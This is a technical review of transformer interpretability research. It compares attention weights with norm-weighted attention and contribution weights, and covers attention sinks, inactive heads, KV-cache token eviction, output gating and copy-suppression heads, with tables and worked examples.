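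The main test excluded attention sinks because removing those tokens does great damage and would have dominated the comparison. The ranking of the scores therefore applies only to ordinary tokens.

The test favours output-weighted scores in one respect, because setting a write vector to zero deletes a term whose length is exactly the norm-weighted attention. That score is therefore bound to measure the immediate change well. The large improvement from including direction is less obvious in advance, so it is stronger evidence that direction matters to the rest of the model.

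The result also combines two grades of agreement, within heads and across heads. With one threshold per layer, tokens from different heads are ranked together, so attention can do badly because it ranks the heads wrongly, even though it may rank the positions within each head quite well.

Dividing by the layer's output length can't change how heads compare at a given query position, because that length is the same for every head there. It only gives more weight to query positions where the layer writes little. Cunningham and Cirone nonetheless read the small gain from this division as a sign that each head's influence on the layer matters.

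### How much of the contribution attention explains

Without removing anything, Cunningham and Cirone also measured how well attention predicts contribution weights. They sampled five million combinations of head, query and source position in Llama-3.1-8B and fitted the contribution weights with a single slope. The $R^2$ values below are the share of variance each product explains for all tokens except the first. Relative length is the length of the write vector divided by the length of the output.

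| Predictor | Web text | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Attention × relative length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Attention × cosine with the output | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Relative length × cosine with the output | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The $R^2$ of 0.834 is for the product of attention and direction, without length. The product of all three factors is the contribution weight, so its $R^2$ would be 1. Adding direction to attention raises the explained variance by 0.385, while adding length instead raises it by 0.130. Without attention, length and direction together explain almost nothing.

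The $R^2$ of 0.449 comes from fitting a single slope to all heads. If attention were exactly proportional to contribution in every head, but with a different constant in each, $R^2$ would still be below 1, so 0.449 doesn't show how closely the two agree within a typical head. $R^2$ also depends heavily on the few largest contributions, which makes it a poor measure of how well attention matches the order of the many small ones.

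Length seems to matter even less when contributions are measured against the head's output instead of the layer's. The ratio of contribution weight to attention weight is relative length times cosine, and Cunningham and Cirone found a correlation of 0.949 between this ratio and the cosine alone. This suggests that differences in direction, rather than length, cause most of the mismatch within heads.

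They also report weak correlations between the factors. On a logarithmic scale, attention correlated at −0.287 with relative length and 0.147 with the absolute cosine, while length and cosine correlated at −0.070. They conclude that high attention alone does not imply a high contribution. The conclusion is correct, but it depends on how much length and cosine vary, which correlations don't measure. If all write vectors had nearly the same length, attention would be a good guide to norm-weighted attention even if the small remaining differences in length were unrelated to attention.

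Whether length adds useful information also depends on the task. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a classifier to find statements in model-written text that the source document does not support. Its inputs were features summarizing the attention in each head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct as that model read the text. They tested ordinary and norm-weighted attention using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. On question answering, ordinary attention scored 56.3 and norm-weighted attention 55.6. On summaries, norm-weighted attention scored higher, 44.5 compared with 42.7, and on descriptions of structured data the two were nearly equal. Small differences are not surprising, because the classifier can learn a separate scale for each head. This can account for some heads writing longer vectors than others, so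 only differences in length within a head would add information.

### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

Methods that save memory by deleting the keys and values of some earlier tokens offer a more practical test. After a deletion, the softmax divides the remaining attention weights by their sum, so the head's output changes both because some terms are missing and because the others grow. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *CriticalKV*, derive a limit on the total change. Let $K$ be the set of tokens that stay and $m$ their share of the original attention. The new output $o'_i$ differs from the old one by

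$$o'_i - o_i = \left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right) \sum_{j \in K} \alpha_{ij} w_j - \sum_{j \notin K} \alpha_{ij} w_j$$

By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert o'_i - o_i \rVert_1 \le \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \lVert w_j \rVert_1 - \left(2 - \frac{1}{m}\right) \sum_{j \in K} \alpha_{ij} \lVert w_j \rVert_1$$

The subscript 1 means that Feng and colleagues measure length as the sum of the absolute values of the entries. They measure it after applying the output matrix.

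If $m$ is above one half, the bracket is positive, and keeping tokens with high norm-weighted attention lowers the limit. Feng and colleagues therefore fill half of the available memory with the most-attended tokens, which capture more than half of the attention in over 99 percent of heads, and fill the other half by norm-weighted attention. If all write vectors had the same length $\ell$, the limit would be $2\ell(1-m)$, and keeping the most-attended tokens would minimise it. Equal lengths would therefore also justify deleting tokens by attention alone.

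Feng and colleagues added their rule to three existing methods and tested them on a long-context benchmark with 40 percent of the tokens kept in memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score of Fu and colleagues' method, which divides memory between heads, rose from 80.0 to 89.3, close to the 91.1 the model scored with all tokens in memory. The average for a method that gives every head the same amount of memory rose from 67.9 to 76.9. The rule reduced the average change in the head's output in 92 percent of Llama's heads and 86 percent of Mistral-7B's. However, the third method's score fell from 71 to 65 on one of the harder search tasks.

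The limit treats all missing vectors as if they added up in the worst possible way. For a single token, one can write down the exact change, as Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, do:

$$o'_i - o_i = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{ij}}\,(o_i - w_j)$$

The effect of deleting a token depends on the distance between its write vector and the output, so the length of the write vector can be misleading. If the write vector equals the output, deleting the token doesn't change the output, however long the vector is. Adding the same vector to every write vector also leaves this distance unchanged, but it can change norm-weighted attention.

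In the example head, deleting position 1, 2 or 3 in this way moves the output by 1.03, 0.61 or 0.31. These changes follow the order of the attention weights (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), whereas norm-weighted attention ranks the positions 2, 3, 1. Position 1 writes almost nothing, but it takes up 60 percent of the attention, so removing it lets the other two positions write much more. Norm-weighted attention is the right measure of the immediate change when an experiment sets the write vector to zero, but attention can be the better guide when the experiment deletes the token and rescales the remaining weights.

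Finding the best set of tokens to delete is computationally intractable in general, so Zhang and colleagues score each token separately. They tested this scoring on texts of 128,000 tokens with 5 percent of the memory. The table gives average scores on the same benchmark as above. SnapKV is a widely used method that ranks tokens by attention.

| Tokens kept by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Mistral-7B-512K |
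|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Attention (SnapKV) | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Attention, then norm-weighted attention (CriticalKV) | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Distance from the output (DropKV) | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

In this setting, accounting for length hardly helped and made Llama's score slightly worse, while accounting for distance from the output helped all three models. Most of the gain came from two search tasks, on one of which Mistral's score rose from 47.8 under SnapKV to 92.2. On a second benchmark, which has more realistic tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method beat the best competitor by less than one point on each model.

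The comparison with SnapKV changes both the score and how it is added up. Zhang and colleagues square their score before summing it over the last eight query positions, which favours tokens that matter a great deal to one query over tokens that matter a little to all of them, and some of the gain may come from this squaring. They also measure distance before the output matrix, where an invertible change to the value and output matrices could alter the distance without altering what the model computes. The good results suggest this is not a serious problem in these models, but write vectors would be safer. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) applies the same deletion formula to write vectors, which lets it add the changes from all heads to get the change in the residual stream.

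### Normalising the values by design

A designer could make the lengths more equal by scaling every value to length 1 before the head averages them. Each write vector's length would then lie between the smallest and largest singular values of $W_O$, so $k$ could not exceed the ratio of the largest to the smallest. This limit holds on every text, while the earlier one depends on how much of each input lies in the subspace. But the lengths would be exactly equal on all texts only if $W_O$ stretched every direction by the same factor. The write vectors could still point in different directions, so contribution weights could differ from attention as much as before.

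Researchers trained two GPT-2 models to predict text, one of them with value vectors of length 1, and the two had virtually identical training performance. These models apparently did not need value lengths to vary, perhaps because the attention weights and the output matrix could compensate for the fixed length.

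## Tokens and heads with high attention and little output

Attention sinks are far from meeting the equal-length condition. In many heads of a trained language model, the first token gets most of the attention, but its write vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. Suppose the first token gets 0.7 of the attention, thirty other tokens get 0.01 each, and the first token's write vector is a tenth as long as theirs. The first token then supplies $0.07/0.37$, or 19 percent, of the norm-weighted attention. It still ranks first, because each of the other tokens supplies less than 3 percent. A sink can therefore keep attention weights from being proportional to norm-weighted attention without changing which token ranks first.

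*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) shows this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The token that marks the beginning of the text takes a large share of the attention in many heads, but its write vectors are much shorter on average than those of other tokens. Its residual stream vector is much longer than theirs in nearly every layer, but the normalisation before each head removes the extra length. The short write vectors must therefore come from how the learned gains and the value and output matrices transform this input.

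### How training produces a sink

To find out why this happens, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a single head on an artificial task. Each text begins with a start token, followed by characters whose probabilities usually depend only on the previous character. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger. In the trained model, the MLP predicts the ordinary characters and the head does the copying. At a trigger, the head attends to the character it has to copy. Everywhere else, it attends mostly to the start token and writes very little. Zeroing the head made the copying worse than random guessing but left the ordinary predictions unchanged.

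Guo and colleagues call a head dormant at positions where it attends mainly to a sink and adds little to the residual stream, and active at positions where it attends to relevant tokens and adds a lot. The same head can be dormant at some positions in a text and active at others.

A simplified version of the model shows how the sink forms. Let $a$ be the exponential of the head's score for the start token, and let the $M$ other tokens have scores of zero, so that each has an exponential of one. Write $b$ for the start token's write vector and $z$ for the sum of the other write vectors. The head then writes

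$$o_i = \frac{a\,b + z}{a + M}$$

In this model, the head writes directly to the logits. At an ordinary character, the MLP's prediction is already right, so the head makes it worse unless it adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If $b$ is harmless in this sense, only $z/(a+M)$ distorts the prediction, and training reduces the distortion by increasing $a$. Guo and colleagues prove that the score grows like half the logarithm of the training time, so $a$ grows like the square root of the training time. Once $a$ is large, nearly all of $b$ reaches the output, and training removes almost everything from $b$ except a shift common to all logits. By their estimate, this shortens $b$ to about $1/\sqrt{V}$ of its initial length, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, or one eighth for the 64 tokens of this task. More attention on the start token therefore shortens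 its write vector, which makes the token safer to attend to. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

Their theorem also gives the vectors $b$ with which the head does no harm at all. For any constant $c$, these are

$$b = c\,\mathbf{1} - \frac{z}{a}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Guo and colleagues emphasise that $b$ is short, but the formula also determines its direction. Apart from the common shift, $b$ points exactly opposite to the sum of what the other tokens write.

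In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, $a = 90$, $M = 10$ and $z = (6, 3, 0)$, the start token gets 0.9 of the attention. With $c = 0.033$, its write vector is $(-0.033, 0, 0.033)$, while the average of the other write vectors is $(0.6, 0.3, 0)$, about 14 times as long. The head writes $(0.03, 0.03, 0.03)$, so no probability changes. The start token's contribution weight is zero because its write vector is perpendicular to this output.

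The theorem does not require $a$ to be large, since a smaller $a$ with a longer $b$ would cancel $z$ just as well. But the simplified model assumes that $z$ is the same at every position. In real text $z$ varies, and a fixed vector can cancel only its average. A large weight on the start token shrinks what remains, which may be one reason trained models end up with strong sinks.

The full one-layer model behaved much as the theory predicts. It had nearly learned the task after 1,000 training steps, but the start token's score kept rising for tens of thousands more steps while that token's write vector kept shrinking. When Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to one, the model learned the task without forming a sink.

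They found a similar development in OLMo-7B, a language model whose developers published its weights at many stages of training. In layer 24, the combined attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1, while the write vectors of these two tokens shrank until they were much smaller than those of the other tokens. This measurement comes from one layer and the same two short sentences. It fits the theory, but it can't show that the toy model's mechanism produced this pattern in OLMo.

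The theory also predicts that all ordinary query positions give the sink about the same score, and Guo and colleagues observed this in OLMo too. A fixed part of the query would be a simple way to produce such scores. GPT-2 has a learned query bias, which adds the same amount to every query's score for a given key. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting this bias to zero drastically weakens the sink. But Llama models develop sinks without a query bias, so there must be other ways to get the same result.

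### The first token's share in Llama models

Cunningham and Cirone measured the first token's average weight in three Llama models on web text:

| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token gets 71 percent of the attention but supplies 14 percent of the layer's output, a fifth of its share of the attention. That is still far more than the 1.3 percent or so it would average over all query positions if every token counted equally in a text of 512 tokens.

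The table gives figures for the 3B and 8B models that are identical to three decimals, probably because of a copying error. The 3B figures are probably the wrong ones, since the paper's text discusses these figures as those of the 8B model. The paper also states that contribution weights lower the first token's share further than norm-weighted attention does, but in the 1B model the share is 0.243 with contribution weights and 0.147 with norm-weighted attention.

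The norm-weighted figures may also be on a different scale, because the paper's averaging formula does not rescale norm-weighted attention to sum to one. If Cunningham and Cirone applied the formula as written, 0.159 is an average length rather than a share, and is not directly comparable with the other two measures. This problem does not affect the comparison between attention and contribution weights.

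On web text, attention alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights when the first token was excluded, but only 5.5 percent when it was included. Multiplying attention by relative length ra the explained share to 48.9 percent with the first token included, while multiplying it by the cosine raised it only to 30.5 percent. An analyst who keeps the first token in the data should therefore correct for length first, although direction was the more useful correction for the other tokens.

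The sink also makes attention look more concentrated than it is. In the 8B model, the average entropy of attention is 1.21 when the first token is included, the same as if attention were spread equally over about 3.4 tokens. Excluding the first token raises the equivalent number of tokens to 13.6.

### Whether sinks are passive

Guo and colleagues' account resembles the older no-operation view, that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing useful to add. In the simplest form of this view, the sink absorbs attention that would otherwise do harm, and what the sink itself writes should be irrelevant. Cunningham and Cirone disagree, arguing that sinks actively suppress information by writing in the opposite direction to other tokens.

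They first report that in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's write vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of other tokens, while the other tokens' write vectors have a similarity of about 0.2 with each other. If many small attention weights fall on irrelevant tokens, the component shared by those tokens' write vectors adds up and pushes the output in its direction. A sink whose write vector points the opposite way can cancel some of this push.

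They also reduced the sink's contribution by multiplying the first token's value vector by a factor between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30, and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the no-operation view, because removing an irrelevant vector should not change perplexity.

The test is weaker evidence for the claim that the sink matters because it cancels what other tokens write. When a head gives the sink about 0.7 of its attention at most positions, the sink adds nearly the same vector at each of them, so it acts like a learned bias. Later layers were trained with that bias in place, so removing it from 29 layers at once could harm them whatever direction the bias has. A better test would compare the damage from removing only the part of the sink's write vector that opposes the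 other tokens with the damage from removing only the rest.

A second experiment has a similar weakness. Cunningham and Cirone drew a cone around the average direction of the ordinary write vectors, wide enough to contain 90 percent of them. Short head outputs lay outside this cone when the sink was present and inside it when they set the sink's vector to zero. But without the sink's vector, a head's output is a positively weighted sum of ordinary write vectors. Such a sum usually lies inside a cone that contains most of those vectors, so the result follows largely from the arithmetic.

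Cunningham and Cirone's main removal test covered only ordinary tokens, but they also ran a version in which sinks could be removed. In that version, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did gradual damage. They conclude that attention wrongly identifies sinks as the most critical tokens. In their main test, however, a score is considered good if removing the tokens it ranks highest does the most damage. Attention did better by that standard here, because these models depend on the sinks even though the sinks carry little meaning.

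### How much a sink can shorten the output

The third part of Cunningham and Cirone's argument concerns the length of the output. In their quadratic model, already described, $\kappa$ is the length of the other tokens' average write vector and $\gamma$ is its inner product with the sink's write vector. If $s$ is the length of the sink's write vector, the output is shortest when the attention on the sink is

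$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\kappa^2 - \gamma}{\kappa^2 - 2\gamma + s^2}$$

Let $\kappa = 1$, $s = 0.2$ and the cosine between the two vectors be −0.2, so that $\gamma = -0.04$. The output is then shortest, with a length of about 0.185, when the attention on the sink is $1.04/1.12$, or about 0.93. With all the attention on the sink, the length is 0.2. The last column of the table shows the length if the sink's write vector were zero.

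| Attention on the sink | Output length | Output length with a zero sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Cunningham and Cirone are right that the output is not shortest when the sink gets all the attention. They attribute this to the opposing directions of the sink vector and the other tokens' average, but it would also happen if the two were perpendicular. The output would then be shortest, with a length of 0.196, when the sink got 0.96 of the attention. The output is shortest at full attention only if the sink vector is zero or points sufficiently in the same direction as the other tokens' average.

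In this example, the sink's vector shortens the output by at most 2 percent, and only while the sink has less than two thirds of the attention. Above two thirds, it lengthens the output. The shortening can be larger when the sink's vector opposes the average of many tokens' vectors, because averaging removes much of what those vectors don't share. Suppose many ordinary tokens have vectors of equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.2 between each pair and −0.2 between each of them and the sink's vector. The cosine between the sink's vector and their average is then about −0.45, and the sink's vector could shorten the output by up to 11 percent. So most of the reduction in length comes from taking attention away from the other tokens, and the direction of the sink's vector makes a small difference.

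Direction could still matter for later layers, even where it hardly affects length. The two views are also easier to reconcile than Cunningham and Cirone suggest. In the solution to Guo and colleagues' toy model, the sink's vector is short and cancels what the other tokens write, and both properties leave the prediction unchanged. A head can therefore contribute nothing useful even when its sink writes something.

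### Heads that write little

Guo and colleagues give an example of a dormant head in a trained model. On Wikipedia text, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends mostly to the first token, and zeroing its output hardly changes the model's loss. On computer code from GitHub, the head attends mostly to other tokens, and zeroing its output raises the loss substantially. A list of unimportant heads compiled from Wikipedia text would therefore include a head that matters for code.

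Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared ways to find such heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They began with six scores:

- the average attention on the first token
- the average entropy of the attention pattern
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
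- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output

Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the layer gives six more scores. A head counts as potentially inactive if its score for attention on the first token is above a threshold, or if any of its other scores is below a threshold.

The scores select very different heads. On 100 web texts, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the thresholds so that each score picked about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair of scores, they divided the number of heads that both picked by the number that at least one picked. The highest value was 0.58, between the average output length and the output length at the last token, so these two scores share about 73 percent of their heads. Apart from the rescaled version of first-token attention, no score shared more than 19 percent of its selected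 heads with first-token attention, compared with about 10 percent for a random choice. At this end of the ranking, the order of heads by first-token attention barely matches their order by output length.

To check whether the selected heads were inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed them while the models answered MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They selected the heads separately for each input, so a head could be zeroed for one question and kept for the next. For each score, they then found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

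The best score for each model, excluding first-token attention, identified an average of 12.2 percent of heads. First-token attention identified only 4.6 percent, so it missed more than 7 percent of all heads. The most reliable score was a head's average output length divided by the average for its layer. Ranked by accuracy over the whole range of removals, it came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. First-token attention came first in two, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B.

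The gap of 7 percentage points overstates the advantage of any single score, because it compares first-token attention with the best of eleven alternatives, chosen separately for each model on the same questions. The four OLMo-2 models also account for much of the gap. Without them, the averages are 10.3 and 5.9 percent, a gap of 4.4 points. Each score had only seven thresholds, so a small change in accuracy can move the result by several points. Still, the gap was similar or larger on two other benchmarks. The averages were 21.4 and 10.0 percent on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, and 14.5 and 6.9 percent on WinoGrande, which tests the ability to tell what a pronoun refers to.

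First-token attention probably does badly in some models because their sinks are elsewhere. OLMo-2 models use a second sink later in the text, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, selecting 15 percent of heads on MMLU required a threshold of only 0.077, so the selection included heads that gave the first token as little as 8 percent of their attention, which is hardly a sink. An attention-only score that finds sinks at any position would be a fairer comparison. Entropy comes closest to this, and it was not the best score for any model on any of the three benchmarks.

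"Inactive" in these results means that the model can answer the questions without the head, and a short output is only one possible reason. The OLMo-2 base model could lose 8.3 percent of its heads on MMLU, and the version after the first stage of fine-tuning could lose 19.0 percent, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of any score. The number of heads a model can do without therefore depends on more than how much those heads write. The tests also cover only multiple-choice questions that the model answers in one pass. When a model generates a longer text, wrongly removing one head can change a token and affect everything after it.

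### Measuring a head's output before the output matrix

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure the averaged value, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, rather than the vector that the head adds to the residual stream. They say they left out the output matrix because it mixes the heads and may make some of them cancel. They add that this choice does not affect the removal, since zeroing the averaged value also zeroes what the head writes.

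Scoring heads before the output matrix is applied can affect which heads are pruned. Like the length of a single value vector, this score depends on how a head's scale is split between its value and output matrices, so a head that writes almost nothing can look very active. Dividing by the layer's average does not correct this, because the split can differ between groups of heads that share values. Each head has its own block of the output matrix, so what it writes can be measured separately even though the matrix mixes the heads.

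Sandoval-Segura and colleagues checked three models with the length measured after the output matrix. The removable shares on MMLU were:

| Model | First-token attention | Output length before the matrix | Output length after the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The averages for the two output lengths are 8.6 and 8.3 percent, so training does not seem to have produced very uneven scales in these models. But neither version measures cancellation between heads. Two heads that write long, opposite vectors both look active, even if the layer's output would be the same without the pair. Contribution weights measured against the layer's output are designed to detect such cancellation. Output length can also understate a head's importance, because a short vector can matter a great deal if later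 layers are sensitive to its direction.

### Gates on the output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, give heads a way to write little without attending to a sink. In the simplest version, each head computes a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 from the input at the query position and multiplies its output by it:

$$o_i = g_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, w_j$$

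For one head and one query position, this gate multiplies every token's contribution by the same number, so it doesn't affect how well attention weights match contributions. It matters a lot when comparing heads or query positions. For example, a head with 0.8 of its attention on the answer and a gate of 0.05 writes less from the answer than an otherwise identical head with 0.2 of its attention there and a gate of 0.9.

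The version that worked best has a separate gate for each entry of the averaged value. Write $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, (g_i \odot v_j)\, W_O$$

In this gated design, the write vector depends on the query position as well as the source position. Suppose two tokens have values $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each gets half the attention, and the output matrix preserves length. With a gate of $(1, 0.1)$, the norm-weighted scores are 0.5 and 0.05. At another query position with the same attention and a gate of $(0.1, 1)$, they are 0.05 and 0.5. A standard head would produce the same output at both positions, because the tokens and attention weights are the same. Any output-weighted measure of a gated head therefore has to include the gate.

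Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens each and measured the average attention on the first token:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 6.026 |
| On the head's output, one per entry | 0.048 | 5.761 |
| On the head's output, one per head | 0.073 | 5.792 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 0.301 | 5.801 |
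| On each value, before averaging | 0.297 | 5.820 |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 0.364 | 5.917 |
| On the head's output, never below one half | 0.451 | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had its own gate, the gate depended on the query, and it could close almost completely. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116, so heads often wrote only a small part of what their attention would otherwise have produced. A gate on each value left a considerable sink. That gate depends on the source token, so a head can't use it to write a lot at one query position and little at another from the same tokens. (Qiu and colleagues write that gating the values does not reduce attention on the first token, but their own figures show a fall from 0.467 to 0.297.)

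These results support the no-operation view. The single gate per head can only scale the head's output down, not subtract a particular direction from it, but that was enough to reduce the attention on the first token to 0.073 while improving the model's predictions. If sinks served mainly to cancel a common direction, we would expect more of the sink to remain. The sink hardly shrank in the version whose gate never falls below one half, which is a useful control because it adds much the same flexibility to the model but can't bring a head's output close to zero.

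### Learned sinks in the softmax

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes another solution, which changes the attention weights themselves. Each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, so that it can pay no attention to any token. If we write $t$ for this number's exponential, the weights are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{t + \sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}$$

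The attention weights now sum to less than one. The formula is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a fixed score and a write vector of zero, which is a perfectly passive sink. With exponentials of 6, 3 and 1 for three real tokens, ordinary softmax gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding $t = 90$ to the denominator reduces the weights to 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the head writes a tenth as much in the same direction. The learned number is the same for every query, but its effect depends on the real tokens' scores. If a relevant token with an exponential of 900 joins these three, it gets 90 percent of the attention and the learned sink gets only 9 percent.

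The ratios between the real tokens' weights stay the same, so the conditions for proportional agreement and position-order agreement within a head do not change, but formulas that assume the weights sum to one do change. The attention outside a span is no longer $1 - M_i(S)$, and a head with the same readout $r$ at every token now adds $r \sum_j \alpha_{ij}$ to the logit instead of $r$. Software that rescales the weights to sum to one before drawing a heat map hides how much the head writes.

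The model card does not report how much attention the first token still receives in these models, so it provides no evidence that the learned number removes ordinary sinks. Qiu and colleagues measured a different design, so their results can't replace the missing measurement.

Output gates and learned sinks both make first-token attention a poor test for dormant heads. In a standard model, heavy attention on a sink is some evidence that a head is writing little. But a head with a closed gate can write almost nothing while its attention is concentrated on a relevant sentence, and a head with a learned sink can appear to do the same if software has rescaled its attention weights. Measuring the length of the head's output after the gate and the output matrix would show that the head is writing little in both cases.

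## Heads that attend to the right text and write something else

A head can attend to a relevant token and write a long vector from it without changing the answer's logit, if that vector is perpendicular to the answer's direction. If the vector points against the answer's direction, more attention to the token lowers the logit further. Norm-weighted attention, like the attention pattern, does not reveal either case because it ignores the vector's direction.

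### Copy suppression

The best-studied example of opposition is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains its behaviour with the text "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that token's logit, so "war" becomes more likely.

McDougall and colleagues first used the model's parameters alone to calculate, for every token in the vocabulary, how each logit would change if the head attended only to that token. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. They then selected cases in web text where the head attended strongly to a source token. In 78.24 percent of those cases, the source token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most.

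This is the copying assumption W1 with the sign reversed. Instead of $u_{t_j}$, the head writes roughly $-s\,u_{t_j}$, where $s$ is a positive number, so it changes the attended token's own logit by

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\langle u_{t_j}, -s\,u_{t_j} \rangle = -s\,\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert u_{t_j} \rVert^2$$

If a head fits this description exactly, its attention pattern is a good guide to which tokens it affects and how strongly, but does not show that the effect is negative.

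The real head comes fairly close. McDougall and colleagues kept only the negative component of each weighted write vector along the source token's unembedding vector. This preserved 81.1 percent of the head's direct effect, measured by comparing the model's predicted probabilities before and after the change. When they also kept only the 5 percent of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, 76.9 percent of the effect remained.

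The head's attention depends on what the model is about to produce. To test this, McDougall and colleagues built queries from the unembedding vectors of single tokens. For 95.72 percent of the vocabulary, the token with the highest attention score was the one used to build the query. If the model produces a token from the needle despite the suppression, the head's most-attended token is also the generated one. Wu and colleagues' token-matching score then gives the head full credit for retrieving an answer it suppressed, while the head's logit contribution is correctly negative.

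This head can make the right answer more likely by lowering a rival's logit, which the logit contribution to the right answer doesn't measure. Suppose the right answer, "war", has a logit of 3 and its main rival, "love", has a logit of 4. Between the two, "war" has a probability of 27 percent. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 2, that probability rises to 73 percent, although the head contributes nothing to the logit of "war". An analyst can capture this effect by replacing $u_y$ with the difference between the unembedding vectors of the right answer and its main rival. Such helpful suppression seems typical of this head. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that the head improved most, and 80 percent of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression.

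### Suppressing heads in larger models

Researchers have since found suppressing heads in somewhat larger models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied three models from the Pythia family. Each model had to continue a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The sentence stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. In each fully trained model, they replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head whose replacement most reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". They then traced that head back through training, using checkpoints published by Pythia's developers.

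The table gives the head's attention from the last position to the second "John", and the projection of the head's output onto the direction that raises the logit of "John". At the early checkpoint, the model chose the wrong name most often.

| Model | Checkpoint | Attention to the second "John" | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | Early | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 160M | 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.34 |
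| 160M | Final | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M | Early | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 410M | Next one measured | 0.722 | −0.25 |
| 410M | Final | 0.336 | −2.10 |
| 1B | Early | 0.014 | −0.03 |
| 1B | Final | 0.527 | −7.27 |

All three heads end up attending to the name and writing against it. In the 410M model, the head's attention to the name fell by more than half between the second checkpoint and the end of training, but its output against the name grew more than eightfold, which is about an 18-fold increase per unit of attention. Some of this increase may be a change of scale, since a model's vectors can grow during training. Either way, attention alone would suggest that the head had become less important.

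In the finished models, replacing these heads reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 logits, from the smallest model to the largest. The models still gave "Mary" the higher logit in 78, 90 and 99 percent of cases, so other components also suppress "John". Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads by the effect of replacing them, so a large effect was expected, but they did not select for negative projections.

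At the early checkpoint, a different set of heads reads the first "John" and raises its logit. To show that these heads copy the name, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only their value vectors at that position with those from a sentence that had "Mary" there. The heads' contribution then moved from "John" towards "Mary" in every model. This kind of experiment alters what the heads write without editing their attention weights, so a score based on those weights would barely change.

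*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) gives some evidence of the same behaviour at 8 billion parameters. It examines how models list several answers to one question, such as the cities of a country. When the model produces its second or third answer, attention to an earlier answer lowers that answer's logit in the later layers. This result is an average over several datasets and models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and over whole layers, so we cannot tell from it how many individual heads suppress earlier answers.

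### Literal and non-literal retrieval

A head can also turn the text it reads into a different token. In literal retrieval, the model repeats words that are easy to find because the question resembles the passage, while non-literal retrieval requires it to use the passage's meaning. Gema and colleagues use the example of a passage about a character called Yuki and the Eiffel Tower, where the answer to the question is "Yuki". They imagine one head that attends strongly to "Eiffel Tower" but contributes nothing to the logit of "Yuki", and another that attends to "Eiffel Tower" much less but raises that logit.

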